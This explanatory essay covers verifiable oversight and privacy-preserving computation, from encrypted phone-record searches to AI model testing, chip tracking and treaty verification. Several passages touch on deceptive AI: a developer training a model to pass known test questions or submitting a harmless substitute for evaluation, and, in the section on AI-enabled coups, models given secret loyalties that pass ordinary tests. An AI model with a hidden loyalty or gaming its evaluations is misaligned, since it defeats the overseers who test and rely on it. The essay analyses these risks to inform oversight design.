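This works because the order of the layers doesn't matter. An agency adds its temporary layer by raising the number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. In a small example, the prime is 23, the "phone number" is 7, and two agencies have the secret powers 3 and 5. If the agency with power 3 goes first, 7 becomes 21 and then 14. If the other agency goes first, 7 becomes 17 and then 14. Real systems use enormous primes, so working backwards is impractical. Ordinary hashes would not protect the numbers, because anyone could hash every possible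 phone number and look for matches.

With 150,000 entries, the 2014 version took nearly two hours and the 2016 version took 10.5 minutes. Either would be fast enough for an investigation that lasts days.

The HuffPost article adds that a judge could limit how many numbers a search may reveal. If three cell towers were all near Justin Bieber concerts, thousands of fans might appear on every list. The search would then stop without naming anyone, and the FBI would have to narrow its request. Chance matches can be a problem even without concerts. If three lists each contained 50,000 phones picked at random from a region with 5 million, any two lists would share about 500 phones, and about 5 would be on all three.

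Segal and colleagues also address searches through a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, a search three calls out can reach 27,000 people, and one popular pizza restaurant can link the suspect to much of the town. In their method, the phone companies keep their records and the agencies receive only an encrypted list of the people within the chosen number of calls. The agencies can then look for numbers that also appear on another list, such as the phones near a crime scene, and decrypt only those. Producing a list of 27,000 took under two minutes. The contact search by Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, requires the agency to already hold the whole network.

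These methods apply only to records that businesses hold, and Segal and colleagues explicitly exclude encrypted information on people's own devices. The methods also can't find a robber who leaves their phone at home, and the person on all three lists could be an innocent courier. If an AI service keeps no record of a conversation, a later search of its records can't find it.

Within those limits, the principle extends well beyond phone lists. Secure multiparty computation can in theory handle any computation, as long as at least one of the parties running it follows the rules. The task must be one that software can do, because cryptography can hide a conversation from the owner of a program that processes it, but not from a human analyst who has to read it.

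This is why Garfinkel thinks AI could eventually help privacy, a view he calls "privacy optimism". He argues that technology has generally given people more privacy from their neighbours and less from governments and companies. AI will probably continue that trend at first. But if AI takes over the analysis and private computation becomes efficient enough, institutions could provide the same services while learning far less about people. The computing overhead is a serious obstacle. Bluemke and colleagues explain that computing directly on encrypted data takes a lot of processing even for simple tasks, while multiparty computation requires the parties to exchange large numbers of messages.

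### Structured transparency in a test of an AI model

Structured transparency generalises these examples. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes it as including rules about when people can learn something and what they can do with it. The paper draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows appropriately. For example, patients tell their doctors things they would not want their employers to know.

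Suppose a public safety institute wants to test whether a company's new AI model would help someone make a dangerous virus. The institute must not get the model's weights, and the company must not get the questions, which contain hazardous knowledge. Four problems stand in the way:

- **Copying.** If the company hands over the weights, it can't control what the institute does with its copy. If the institute hands over the questions, the company could train the model to pass.
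- **Bundling.** The institute only wants a score, but it can't trust a score without information about the model and how the company ran the test.
- **Editing.** The company could submit one model for testing and release another. Bluemke and colleagues added this problem in 2023 to the three that Trask and colleagues had described.
- **Recursive oversight.** A trusted auditor could solve the other problems, but would then hold both the weights and the questions. Somebody would have to watch the auditor.

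Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

| Part | What it ensures | For a letter | For the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information they can't read | The envelope | The test runs without the institute seeing the weights or the company seeing the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to private inputs | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The institute learns a score that reveals little else about the model |
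| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | The institute can check that the company tested the model it is releasing |
| Output verification | The processing was correct | The wax seal | The institute can check that nobody changed its questions or scoring |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | A safe with a combination lock | Any new test needs the approval of the company, the institute and a third body |

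Many companies already let outsiders send questions to a model without giving them the weights. Bluemke and colleagues point out that this prevents copying and lets the company withdraw access. But the company can usually read the questions, and outsiders have to trust that the right model is answering.

Adding privacy alone could make oversight worse, because a company that can hide its model from the institute can more easily submit a harmless substitute. For this reason, Trask and colleagues write that privacy "exists in tension with verification". Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs reduce this tension.

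The framework takes the purpose of an information flow as given. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a company could analyse people's online activity with perfect encryption and use the results to manipulate them. They also say that nobody can truly solve the copy problem. For example, once the institute knows the score, cryptography can't stop it from telling a rival company.

### Limits on what investigators can ask

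A system that answers only narrow questions can reveal a great deal if investigators ask enough of them. In *Security without Dystopia*, Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", lists ways to restrict what investigators can learn. A query budget limits how many questions they can ask, and filters block certain kinds of question. Time windows limit the period they can search, so they can follow a current threat but not read someone's whole history. Multi-key permissions, a form of threshold approval, require several parties to agree. Overseers can also revoke permissions after an abuse.

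Drexler combines these in a design for detecting plans for hijackings, bombings or biological attacks. AI systems inside a secure boundary have access to rich sources of information and can follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat gives them access to more information, much as a subpoena would.

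This would partly answer the objection that narrow questions miss unexpected dangers, because the AI could look for patterns that nobody defined in advance. But it would give up some of the privacy that the search for the bank robber offered. Because the AI would have access to everything, people's privacy would depend on the boundary holding and on nobody changing what the AI may report.

Query budgets can also reduce safety. In the earlier example with 1.2 billion users, the monitor flagged about 1.2 million people, 1,080 of whom were planning attacks. If investigators could open only 10,000 cases and chose among the flags at random, they would find about nine attackers. A budget that small would rule out mass surveillance, but it would help safety only if the AI could rank the most dangerous cases near the top. Time windows can similarly reduce safety when old records contain the first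 signs of a plot.

Bostrom argues that if mass destruction became easy, preventing it might require ubiquitous surveillance. Nielsen (2023) responds in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by asking whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and real-world safeguards elsewhere.

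Nielsen is hopeful mainly because hardly anyone has tried. Most surveillance systems were designed with little outside oversight, rarely gave part of the work to organisations with different motives, and often had no effective competition. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and wonders why such companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. If the reason is competition or the rule of law, it may not carry over to a state system, particularly since he thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly. His proposal is a research question; it includes no design and doesn't show that such a system is possible.

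### How the people being watched can check

The owner of a bag can watch the dog inspect it, but nobody can see what a program in a distant data centre is doing. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll in which an agency uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove that it is still following a publicly approved procedure, and that the procedure has certain formal properties, such as a defined kind of fairness. The agency can do this without publishing the details that would help criminals evade the procedure.

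Segal and colleagues argue that any process that uses private information about people who are not suspects should be public and unclassified, though the details of a particular investigation can stay secret. This lets citizens challenge the procedure. But criminals can read it too, and a robber who knows about cell-tower searches can switch off his phone. The trade-off between accountability and security is therefore smaller than governments often suggest, but it still exists.

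Both approaches assume that the machine runs the software it is supposed to run. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues for open hardware that the people being monitored can check. Suppose a city installs 10,000 cameras that are meant to report only violent attacks, and lets residents take some down at random and compare them with the published design. If the police had secretly altered 5% of the cameras, inspecting 60 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If they had altered only the ten cameras outside ten journalists' homes, the chance would be about 6%. Random inspection is good at deterring mass spying but would often miss spying on a few chosen people, unless those people could demand inspections of the cameras near them.

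Somebody also has to pay for hardware like this. Nielsen shares Buterin's general aim of speeding up protective technologies, but notes that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make the market supply them.

### What several key holders add

Even a machine that everyone can inspect needs someone to decide when it may reveal a name. If one official holds the key and has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of abuse is 10%. Now give keys to five people, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, and require any three to agree. Abuse then needs at least three corrupt holders:

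10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The chance falls from 10% to about 0.9%. Requiring more keys would reduce it further, but it would also make legitimate requests easier to block. The last column below assumes, separately, that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when an urgent request arrives:

| Keys needed out of five | Chance that corrupt holders can abuse the system | Chance that an urgent request fails |
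|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A rule that requires only one of the five keys is worse than a single official, since any corrupt holder can act alone. A rule that requires all five protects privacy best but gives every holder a veto. The phone search by Segal and colleagues works this way, and a corrupt agency could use its veto to protect a friend.

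But if all five holders answer to one government, and that government has a 10% chance of ordering an abuse that they will carry out, the chance of abuse is back to 10%, regardless of the number of keys. Partial dependence also raises the risk considerably. If there is a 5% chance that someone gains control of all five holders, and they are otherwise independent, the chance of abuse is about 5.8%, nearly seven times the figure for full independence. Holders from different branches of government, as the HuffPost article suggests, are probably more independent than five officials in one ministry, but a party that controls every branch could still appoint them all.

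Honest holders can also fail together. If they all rely on the same summary from the agency that wants the information, a misleading summary could lead them all to approve the request. They need some way to examine the evidence themselves, which means a few more people see private material.

Distribution also can't make bad institutions good. If each holder had a 60% chance of being corrupt, the three-of-five rule would raise the chance of abuse from 60% with a single holder to 68%.

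### Why more people might agree to oversight

Supporters of less intrusive oversight expect it to improve safety as well as privacy, because people resist oversight that exposes their secrets. Garfinkel gives the extreme case of someone who cares nothing for privacy and wants cameras in every home. Even that person has a reason to look for something less intrusive, because everyone else would reject the cameras.

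The same applies between countries. Garfinkel notes that inspections under an arms agreement might reveal details of weapons or valuable intellectual property. If inspectors could check compliance without learning these things, governments might sign agreements they would otherwise refuse. Drexler points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections with limits on how often inspectors could visit and what they could see.

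Privacy can also bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a system in which people could report AI accidents anonymously while proving that they work at a particular institution. They describe how Twitter filled with screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat behaving strangely. Some were doctored, so readers couldn't tell which problems were real. A verified but anonymous report would protect the employee and be more useful to a regulator.

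Narrow checks could catch more violations than full inspections if more companies accept them. Suppose full inspections find 90% of the violations at companies that accept them, but only 40% of companies do. Narrow checks find only 60%, but 90% of companies accept them. If violators accept at the same rates as other companies, full inspections catch 36% of all violations and narrow checks catch 54%. But violators have the most to hide, so they may refuse more often. If only half of them accepted narrow checks, while 40% still accepted full inspections, narrow checks would catch 30% of violations and lose their advantage. They would also lose it if a law could force every company to accept full inspections.

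These numbers are invented, and Garfinkel and Drexler do not estimate how many more parties would agree. The effect is most plausible for treaties, because no world government can force a powerful state to let inspectors in.

### A smaller trade-off or none

Supporters of verifiable oversight make two claims. The weaker is that technology and good institutions can reduce the trade-off between privacy and safety, and the stronger is that they can remove it.

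Garfinkel makes the weak claim. He thinks it implausible to deny that the trade-offs exist, and wants people to spend less time arguing about how much privacy to give up and more time looking for ways to give up less. Trask and colleagues also make the weak claim when they write of expanding the "Pareto frontier", the set of best available combinations, where getting more of one thing means accepting less of another. Better tools can move the frontier so that society gets more of both, but it must still choose a point on that frontier. For example, a more sensitive bomb-sniffing dog finds more bombs, but its handler still has to decide how faint a scent should make it bark.

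Segal and colleagues make the strong claim, calling the choice between personal privacy and effective law enforcement a "false dichotomy". Yale Alumni Magazine's *This just in* quotes them as saying "we can have both strong national security and strong privacy protections". They attach conditions, including sound policy and the rule of law. Simmons's "positive sum surveillance" is close to the strong claim, though it too depends on proper design. Drexler rejects the choice between invasive surveillance and vulnerability, but warns that large systems will be complex, have more ways to fail, and have to earn people's trust.

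The strong claim is nearly right in the bank robber case. The FBI wanted the number that appeared on all three lists, and the private search would have given it that number. The FBI would have lost only the chance to use the other 149,999 numbers for something else, which the method is meant to prevent. When investigators can write their whole question as a program and the necessary records exist, collecting the data doesn't give them a better answer.

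The strong claim fails when the question is hard to answer. A monitor that looks for people planning attacks will make the same mistakes whether or not it runs on encrypted data. In the example with 1.2 billion users, cryptography could hide the conversations of users who weren't flagged, but it wouldn't protect the 1.2 million harmless people the monitor flagged or the victims of the 120 attackers it missed.

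## How verification can entrench whoever controls it

Even when verification works perfectly, it enforces rules that someone chose, and it can help those people stay in power. Critics describe several ways this could happen, and a safeguard against one often does little to prevent another.

### Root keys

Computer scientists first had this argument about personal computers. In the early 2000s, an alliance of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD promoted "trusted computing", a standard for PCs that could prove to outsiders which software they were running. The security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) explained the design in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*. When the PC starts up, a chip on the motherboard stores a hash of the PC's hardware and software. If the hash matches an approved state, the chip releases the keys to protected programs and files. If it doesn't, the PC still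 works but the protected material stays locked. The rules come from a server that the software's seller controls.

Anderson warned that "whoever controls the TC infrastructure will acquire a huge amount of power", and he expected abuse to come in steps. First the police would get an order against an image of child abuse, or a manual on sabotaging railway signals, and every compliant PC would delete it. Then people suing for libel or breach of copyright would ask for the same. Eventually a dictator's secret police would delete everything a dissident had ever written on the system, including her tax return and her children's birthday cards.

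Owners could switch the chip off, but they would lose access to their protected files and perhaps their bank accounts. Changing supplier would be hard too. A law firm that wanted a new word processor might need permission from a thousand clients who had sent it protected documents. Anderson also imagined an American president with one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all its PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler raised the same concern about Europe.

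Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected to the same plans in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* and called them "treacherous computing" because someone other than the owner would control the machine. The programs would keep downloading new rules, so the terms could change after users had accepted them and come to depend on the software.

David Safford, an IBM researcher with one of the chips in his own machine, gave the best reply in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He pointed out that the chip could not stop any program from running and that the specification contained no list of approved software. Owners could disable the chip, and they needed a certificate only to prove to someone else that their chip was genuine. He thought blaming the chip for what sellers might build on it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it. Anderson's later text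 (2003) describes the chip as a passive monitor and places the control in the surrounding software and servers.

Events have supported both sides. Anderson thought the drawbacks of switching the chip off might be intolerable by 2008, but they weren't. Stallman wrote in 2015 that the chips had failed as a way to enforce copyright restrictions and were not dangerous. By 2022 he considered the threat real again, partly because of a Google service that verifies whether a phone runs an official version of Android. Some banking apps use it and refuse to work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. As Safford would have predicted, nothing in the phone stops GrapheneOS from running. The banks exclude it, using information from the phone about its software.

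Safford's defence is much weaker when applied to AI oversight. He was defending a chip that protected its owner from outsiders, was seldom used to prove anything to others, and could be switched off. A regulator checking a data centre doesn't trust the owner, needs proof, and would treat switching off the chip as a violation. That proof depends on the chip vendor's signing key and a list of approved software, so whoever controls these can decide which companies may run AI. Anderson's worry about free software would also apply. Anyone could download an open AI model and improve it, but no licensed data centre could run the improved version until the authority approved it.

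The critics' favourite remedy is also unavailable. In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Seth Schoen (2003) proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner sitting at the machine make it report that it was running any software they chose. Outsiders could still detect a virus, because a virus couldn't trigger the override, but they couldn't punish the owner for their own choices. Schoen recalled that Microsoft's MSN had briefly turned away people with rival browsers. They got in by making their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's, which reliable attestation would have prevented.

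Schoen conceded that the owner override would prevent anyone from trusting a computer whose owner they distrust. He thought this was worth it for PCs, but *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reported that the companies had so far resisted the idea. In an AI treaty, the override would defeat the purpose of verification, since any government could make its data centres send false reports.

### Checks that are easy to extend

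Governments that want to read everyone's messages have to overcome public opposition, but a check that doesn't disclose messages provokes much less. Suppose a company proves that none of its users asked for help with a pathogen on an official list. The government could later extend the check to instructions for evading border controls, and then to advice on organising an illegal strike. No extension would expose an innocent person's messages, so each would look harmless to privacy, but together they would let the government police what people ask about.

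*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, a 2015 essay by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, supplies the reasoning behind this worry, though it does not discuss AI oversight. Rogaway argues, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, that "cryptography is about power" and that researchers should ask whom a technique empowers. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as their public key. This is convenient, but a central authority has to issue everyone's secret key and can therefore read everything. Rogaway says the authority's usual name, "private key generator", sounds more like an algorithm than an entity. He makes a similar complaint about differential privacy, whose standard model treats the body that holds everyone's data as the good guy and the people who query it as the threat.

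Rogaway also rejects the idea that privacy is a personal good to be weighed against the collective good of security. He is more concerned that surveillance makes effective dissent impossible. A system could have this effect while revealing very little, because people who know that software checks every request for forbidden topics may avoid those topics even if no human ever reads their words. Counting how many conversations officials open would miss this harm.

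AI also makes searches cheaper. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that whether people consider a search reasonable depends partly on its cost. Police don't examine the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder, because it would waste many hours. If AI can do the work for a small fraction of the cost, examining a hundred times as many records may start to seem reasonable. The essay predicts that concerns about terrorism and war will lead to mass surveillance, which will then spread to less urgent uses.

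Gloria Z hopes to build AI governance on the private AI products that companies already sell, so that regulators would only have to add a checklist. That would make useful oversight easier, but it would also make it easier to add further checks, including harmful ones. Gloria Z recognizes this danger and describes the loss of personal privacy under the guise of AI governance as one of the worst ways such a project could fail.

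Supporters can reply that a narrow check is harder to misuse than raw data. An agency that holds everyone's messages can quickly and secretly search them for something new. If the check's code is public and users' devices verify it, a new search requires new code, and outsiders can see the change. This reply is strong where the whole rule is public.

The reply is weaker if the list must be kept secret, as a list of dangerous pathogens or terrorist code words probably must. Outsiders could then confirm that the list had changed, but not whether the new entry was a real danger, such as a virus, or a political target, such as a trade union.

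### When only the governed are checked

Rogaway recalls the cypherpunks, activists who promoted cryptography as a defence against surveillance. Many of them wanted privacy for individuals and transparency for governments and corporate elites. AI oversight could easily produce the reverse. Companies would prove their compliance to a ministry, and users' requests would pass through certified filters, while the ministry's own use of AI stayed classified. Citizens would be unable to tell whether the rules applied to the people who made them.

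Rogaway experienced this himself on a small scale. In 1996 the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence for the United States, tried to stop another agency from funding his research. He found out only because the official who refused the request was annoyed enough to tell him.

The same mathematics works equally well for checking governments. An agency can prove that it followed an approved procedure, as in the work by Joshua Kroll that Garfinkel describes, and *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggests building "watchmen that watch the watchmen" to catch officials who misuse surveillance systems. But better cryptography doesn't change who can impose these checks. A government can force a company to accept them, while only courts, legislatures or other states can put comparable pressure on a government.

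### Officials who can no longer refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most serious version of the entrenchment argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that persists after the army or the government adopts them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

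Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 30 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If AI replaces all but one of them, the chance falls to 10%. A leader can often replace a single official who refuses, so the chance of stopping the order is lower than 96%, but refusals also delay the order and warn other people.

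If the approved software obeys the president unconditionally, verification could further entrench the president, because attestation would expose an engineer who tried to make the software refuse. Strict enforcement also prevents the small evasions people rely on under bad governments. Stallman writes that people under an evil empire need "a way to lie to the empire's secret police", and attestation is meant to make such lies impossible.

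However, verification could equally protect an AI's refusal to obey unlawful orders. If a legislature approved a military AI trained to reject such orders, attestation could show the courts that nobody had swapped it for a more obedient one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want audits for secret loyalties. But a hash identifies a model without showing how it will behave, so the protection depends on tests that can determine whether the model would refuse.

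### Chip tracking and kill switches

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to verify where the chips end up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies, and signals that the chip exchanges with a server.

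The signals can establish a chip's maximum distance from the server because nothing travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number, as in attestation, and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

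This check reveals little about what the owner is computing, but it could lead to a much more powerful form of control. If a chip needed regular permission from the server to keep working, the tracking system would become a remote off switch. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a requirement from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That requirement covers only verifying whether a chip was diverted, so regular on-site audits could satisfy it without any change to the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the method, so Congress would leave much of the decision about how far to go to officials.

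Industry opposition has focused on practicality. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, feasibility is a poor reason to oppose the bill, and the better objection is to what a working system might later become.

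The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. In November, Newsroom America described it as one of three chip-security bills that might join the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

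China had reacted long before, on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argued that a built-in off switch would help hackers. Reber distinguished such switches from features the owner controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

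Nvidia had a reason to deny it, since it wants to sell chips in China, but even a neutral company's denial could not have settled the matter. Schoen pointed out in 2003 that owners can't easily tell whether a security chip follows its published design, and that such a chip could leak secrets inside the attestation certificates. Gloria Z considers auditing hardware the biggest problem for AI governance. The difficulty of auditing also limits how much power a root key gives its holder, because a country that fears another's off switch has a strong reason to build its own chips, which the other country could neither switch off nor track.

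### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it said was illegal, and that a contractor should not decide how the military operates. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits.

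Anthropic sued in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a separate designation.

Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, which takes the dispute as its starting point, describes the same reduction in the work surveillance takes. A surveillance practice can be legal mainly because it used to take too much work to apply to everyone.

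The dispute also resembles the coup argument on a small scale, with a company in the position of the official who refuses. The company's refusal had limited force because the department could punish it and turn to a competitor. But the department's objection also deserves weight, because if a few AI companies could each veto lawful government policies, they would hold a great deal of power that nobody had voted to give them.

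Verification could have helped with only part of this dispute. The department might have let a court check sealed logs and confirm that nobody had used Claude to search bulk records about Americans, without showing Anthropic any military secrets. But the two sides also disagreed about who should set the limits, and any check would have needed an agreed definition of mass surveillance.

### What the safeguards would block

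Supporters of distributed oversight propose several protections, which work against different dangers:

| Safeguard | Abuse of root keys | Easy extension | Unchecked governments | Loss of human refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals hold the keys | Stops one holder acting alone, but not a cartel | Slows it if each new target needs approval | Little effect | Helps if rivals must approve changes to the state's AI |
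| Open designs | Expose hidden functions, but not unfair rules | Make changes visible | Little effect on classified systems | Little effect |
| Expiry dates | Depends on what expires | Force a new decision | Little effect | Useless after a takeover |
| Governments accept the same checks | Little effect | Reveal secret extensions | Blocks it, if someone can compel them | Can expose an AI loyal to one person |

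Dividing keys among several holders greatly reduces the chance of abuse if the holders are independent, but commercial rivals may not be. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, for example, are all subject to American law. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* complains that Microsoft receives the keys to Windows users' encrypted disks and so can't refuse to give them to the FBI. Coercing all the key holders would be harder if they were in different countries.

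Rivals can also share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Anderson noted that the trusted computing alliance charged high membership fees, which made it hard for small businesses to join. Leading AI companies might similarly agree on safety requirements that only they could afford to meet.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the holders disagree. If a data centre needs all five holders' approval to run a model, any one of them can stop a dangerous project, but any one can also shut out a political opponent. Requiring all five to agree before a model is blocked makes oversight harder to misuse, because one friendly holder can protect the opponent, but it also lets one corrupt holder protect a dangerous project.

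Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) suggests another way to divide control. Under what it calls "lockdown", a chip comes with a fixed set of trusted keys and blocks other software. Under "certainty", owners choose whose keys to trust, and the chip reports whether their software matches. In a treaty, each country could similarly choose which laboratories it trusts to certify the other's software, and the chips would report what they ran without blocking anything. Governments would then have to act openly to punish each other. But the banking apps show that reports alone can still exclude people if everyone who matters relies on the same certifier.

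Open designs have a similar limit. Anyone may modify Android's public core code, which is how GrapheneOS exists, but that doesn't help GrapheneOS users get into their banking apps. Publishing a chip's design helps people find a secret off switch, provided they can also check that the chip matches the design, but it doesn't remove an off switch that the law openly requires.

Expiry dates can limit a regulator's power or increase it, depending on what expires. If the regulator's authority lapses every three years, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to win one to repeal it. This matters because people come to depend on such systems. Anderson predicted that by the time European courts ruled on trusted computing, society might be too addicted to give it up. But if the chips' licences expire instead, every data centre has to keep asking the authority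 for permission, which makes the authority much more powerful.

Requiring governments to accept the same checks is the only one of these safeguards aimed directly at one-way visibility, but it is also the hardest to impose. This is most realistic in a treaty, where each side can refuse to be inspected unless the other is too. Within a country, it needs courts or legislators who can demand the results and act on them. Proof of an abuse may not stop it if AI has already replaced the police who would enforce a court's order.

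### Power that grows in secret

Power could still become concentrated without verification. Two of the routes to concentrated power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best systems, depend on secrecy. A company could sell several ministries a model that passes every ordinary test but has been trained to serve the company's chief executive. A government could build an AI system to track its critics while telling its parliament that it had no such system. Outsiders would need some way to check what was running to detect either one.

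The old critiques of trusted computing apply less to large AI developers than to individuals. Anderson, Stallman and Schoen were defending people against far more powerful companies. An AI developer with 10,000 chips is not in that position, and its freedom to misreport what it runs mostly endangers others. The cypherpunks' preference for privacy for individuals and transparency for elites would therefore support strict checks on the largest data centres and on governments' own AI, but none on laptops.

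A threshold based on computing power would not be a permanent solution. If smaller machines became able to run dangerous models, governments would have a serious safety reason to lower the threshold, and the checks would begin to reach ordinary people. An authority that wanted more control would give the same reason, so outsiders would need to see enough of the evidence to tell whether it was true.

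## Design studies: checking AI development without exposing secrets

Several research groups have worked out in detail how a government could check what an AI developer does without learning the developer's secrets. These design studies describe the equipment and procedure, specify who might try to cheat and with what resources, and examine how the cheating could succeed. Nobody has yet run any of these schemes across a large data centre, so the studies can reveal flaws in a scheme but can't establish that it would work in practice.

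### Accuracy, adherence and completeness

Most of the designs start with a declaration by the developer, much as countries declare their nuclear sites and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Gloria Z's example, the company with 10,000 AI chips also logs every job. An entry might record that at 14:02 a particular server ran model M on input X and produced output Y, with hashes in place of M, X and Y. The verifier must confirm that the log is accurate and complete, and that the work in it follows the rule.

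An entry is inaccurate if the server ran a different model from the one recorded, or if the job took less computing than the company claims. An accurate entry can still record a job that breaks the rule, for example if M is not on the approved list. Even if every entry is accurate and every recorded job follows the rule, the log is incomplete if it leaves some jobs out.

Gloria Z suggests checking adherence by verifying how requests are processed, rather than by reading users' conversations. The approved software would pass every request through a safety filter, send flagged requests to another private AI system for a decision, and add summaries to a log that nobody can alter without being detected. Attestation would show the auditor that this software was running. The auditor would have to test separately whether the filter makes good decisions.

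### A data centre that neither side controls alone

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to treaties between states. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that countries can train large models across many small data centres and that a treaty may have to cover even the secret AI work of armies and spy agencies. In the ideal system, nobody else can tell what the prover computed, but the prover can later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this, so the paper proposes an approximation.

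Suppose countries A and B agree not to train AI on material that would help someone make biological weapons. A wants to keep its training data secret, and B wants to keep its list of dangerous material secret. The scheme would work like this:

1. B's inspectors examine A's data centre and confirm what hardware it contains and how the parts connect. Cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors then watch for tampering, but they can't pick up what the chips compute. The inspectors come back when A replaces equipment, when B demands it, and at random.
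2. The two countries control every route by which data could enter or leave. Devices on the network cables could record all traffic, or gateways could encrypt it with keys from both countries, so that neither could read a copy alone.
3. While A trains its model, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the data and the results. These can come from security features in the chips, from the network equipment, or from both. A and B each receive the commitments, and only A keeps the records behind them.
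4. Later, A sends the encrypted records to a second data centre on neutral ground, which both countries have inspected and continue to monitor. B sends its list. The machines there check A's records against the commitments, so A can't substitute cleaner data.
5. Code that both countries have read compares the records with the list.
6. A and B learn the verdict and nothing else, and the neutral centre deletes the records.

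B could misuse the secret list by adding the name of A's new submarine, then learning from the verdict whether A had trained its model on documents that mention it. Harack and colleagues would let A run its own tests on the hidden parts of B's material, but accept that such tests can never be perfect. A yes-or-no verdict reveals far too little for B to steal the model, but B could use it to answer one well-chosen question, so A would also want to limit the number of verdicts.

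The arrangement gives neither country much power over the other. A keeps its own hardware and data. Nothing enters or leaves the neutral centre unless both agree, and each might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy its machines. But this also lets either country stop the checks whenever it likes. The host country could also threaten to close the centre, which is a reason to have several centres in different places.

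The scheme also requires a rule that software can apply. When the automatic tests give an unclear answer, A and B could call in a human assessor, but they can't wipe the assessor's memory afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessor could send out a single bit, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. The assessor might then have to accept a several-year ban on working for any government or major AI company. For the most sensitive secrets, the assessor might have to live in an isolated compound for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

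On its own, the scheme can't verify AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, because a model with internet access can move data into and out of the sealed area. The scheme therefore can't verify much of what AI agents now do.

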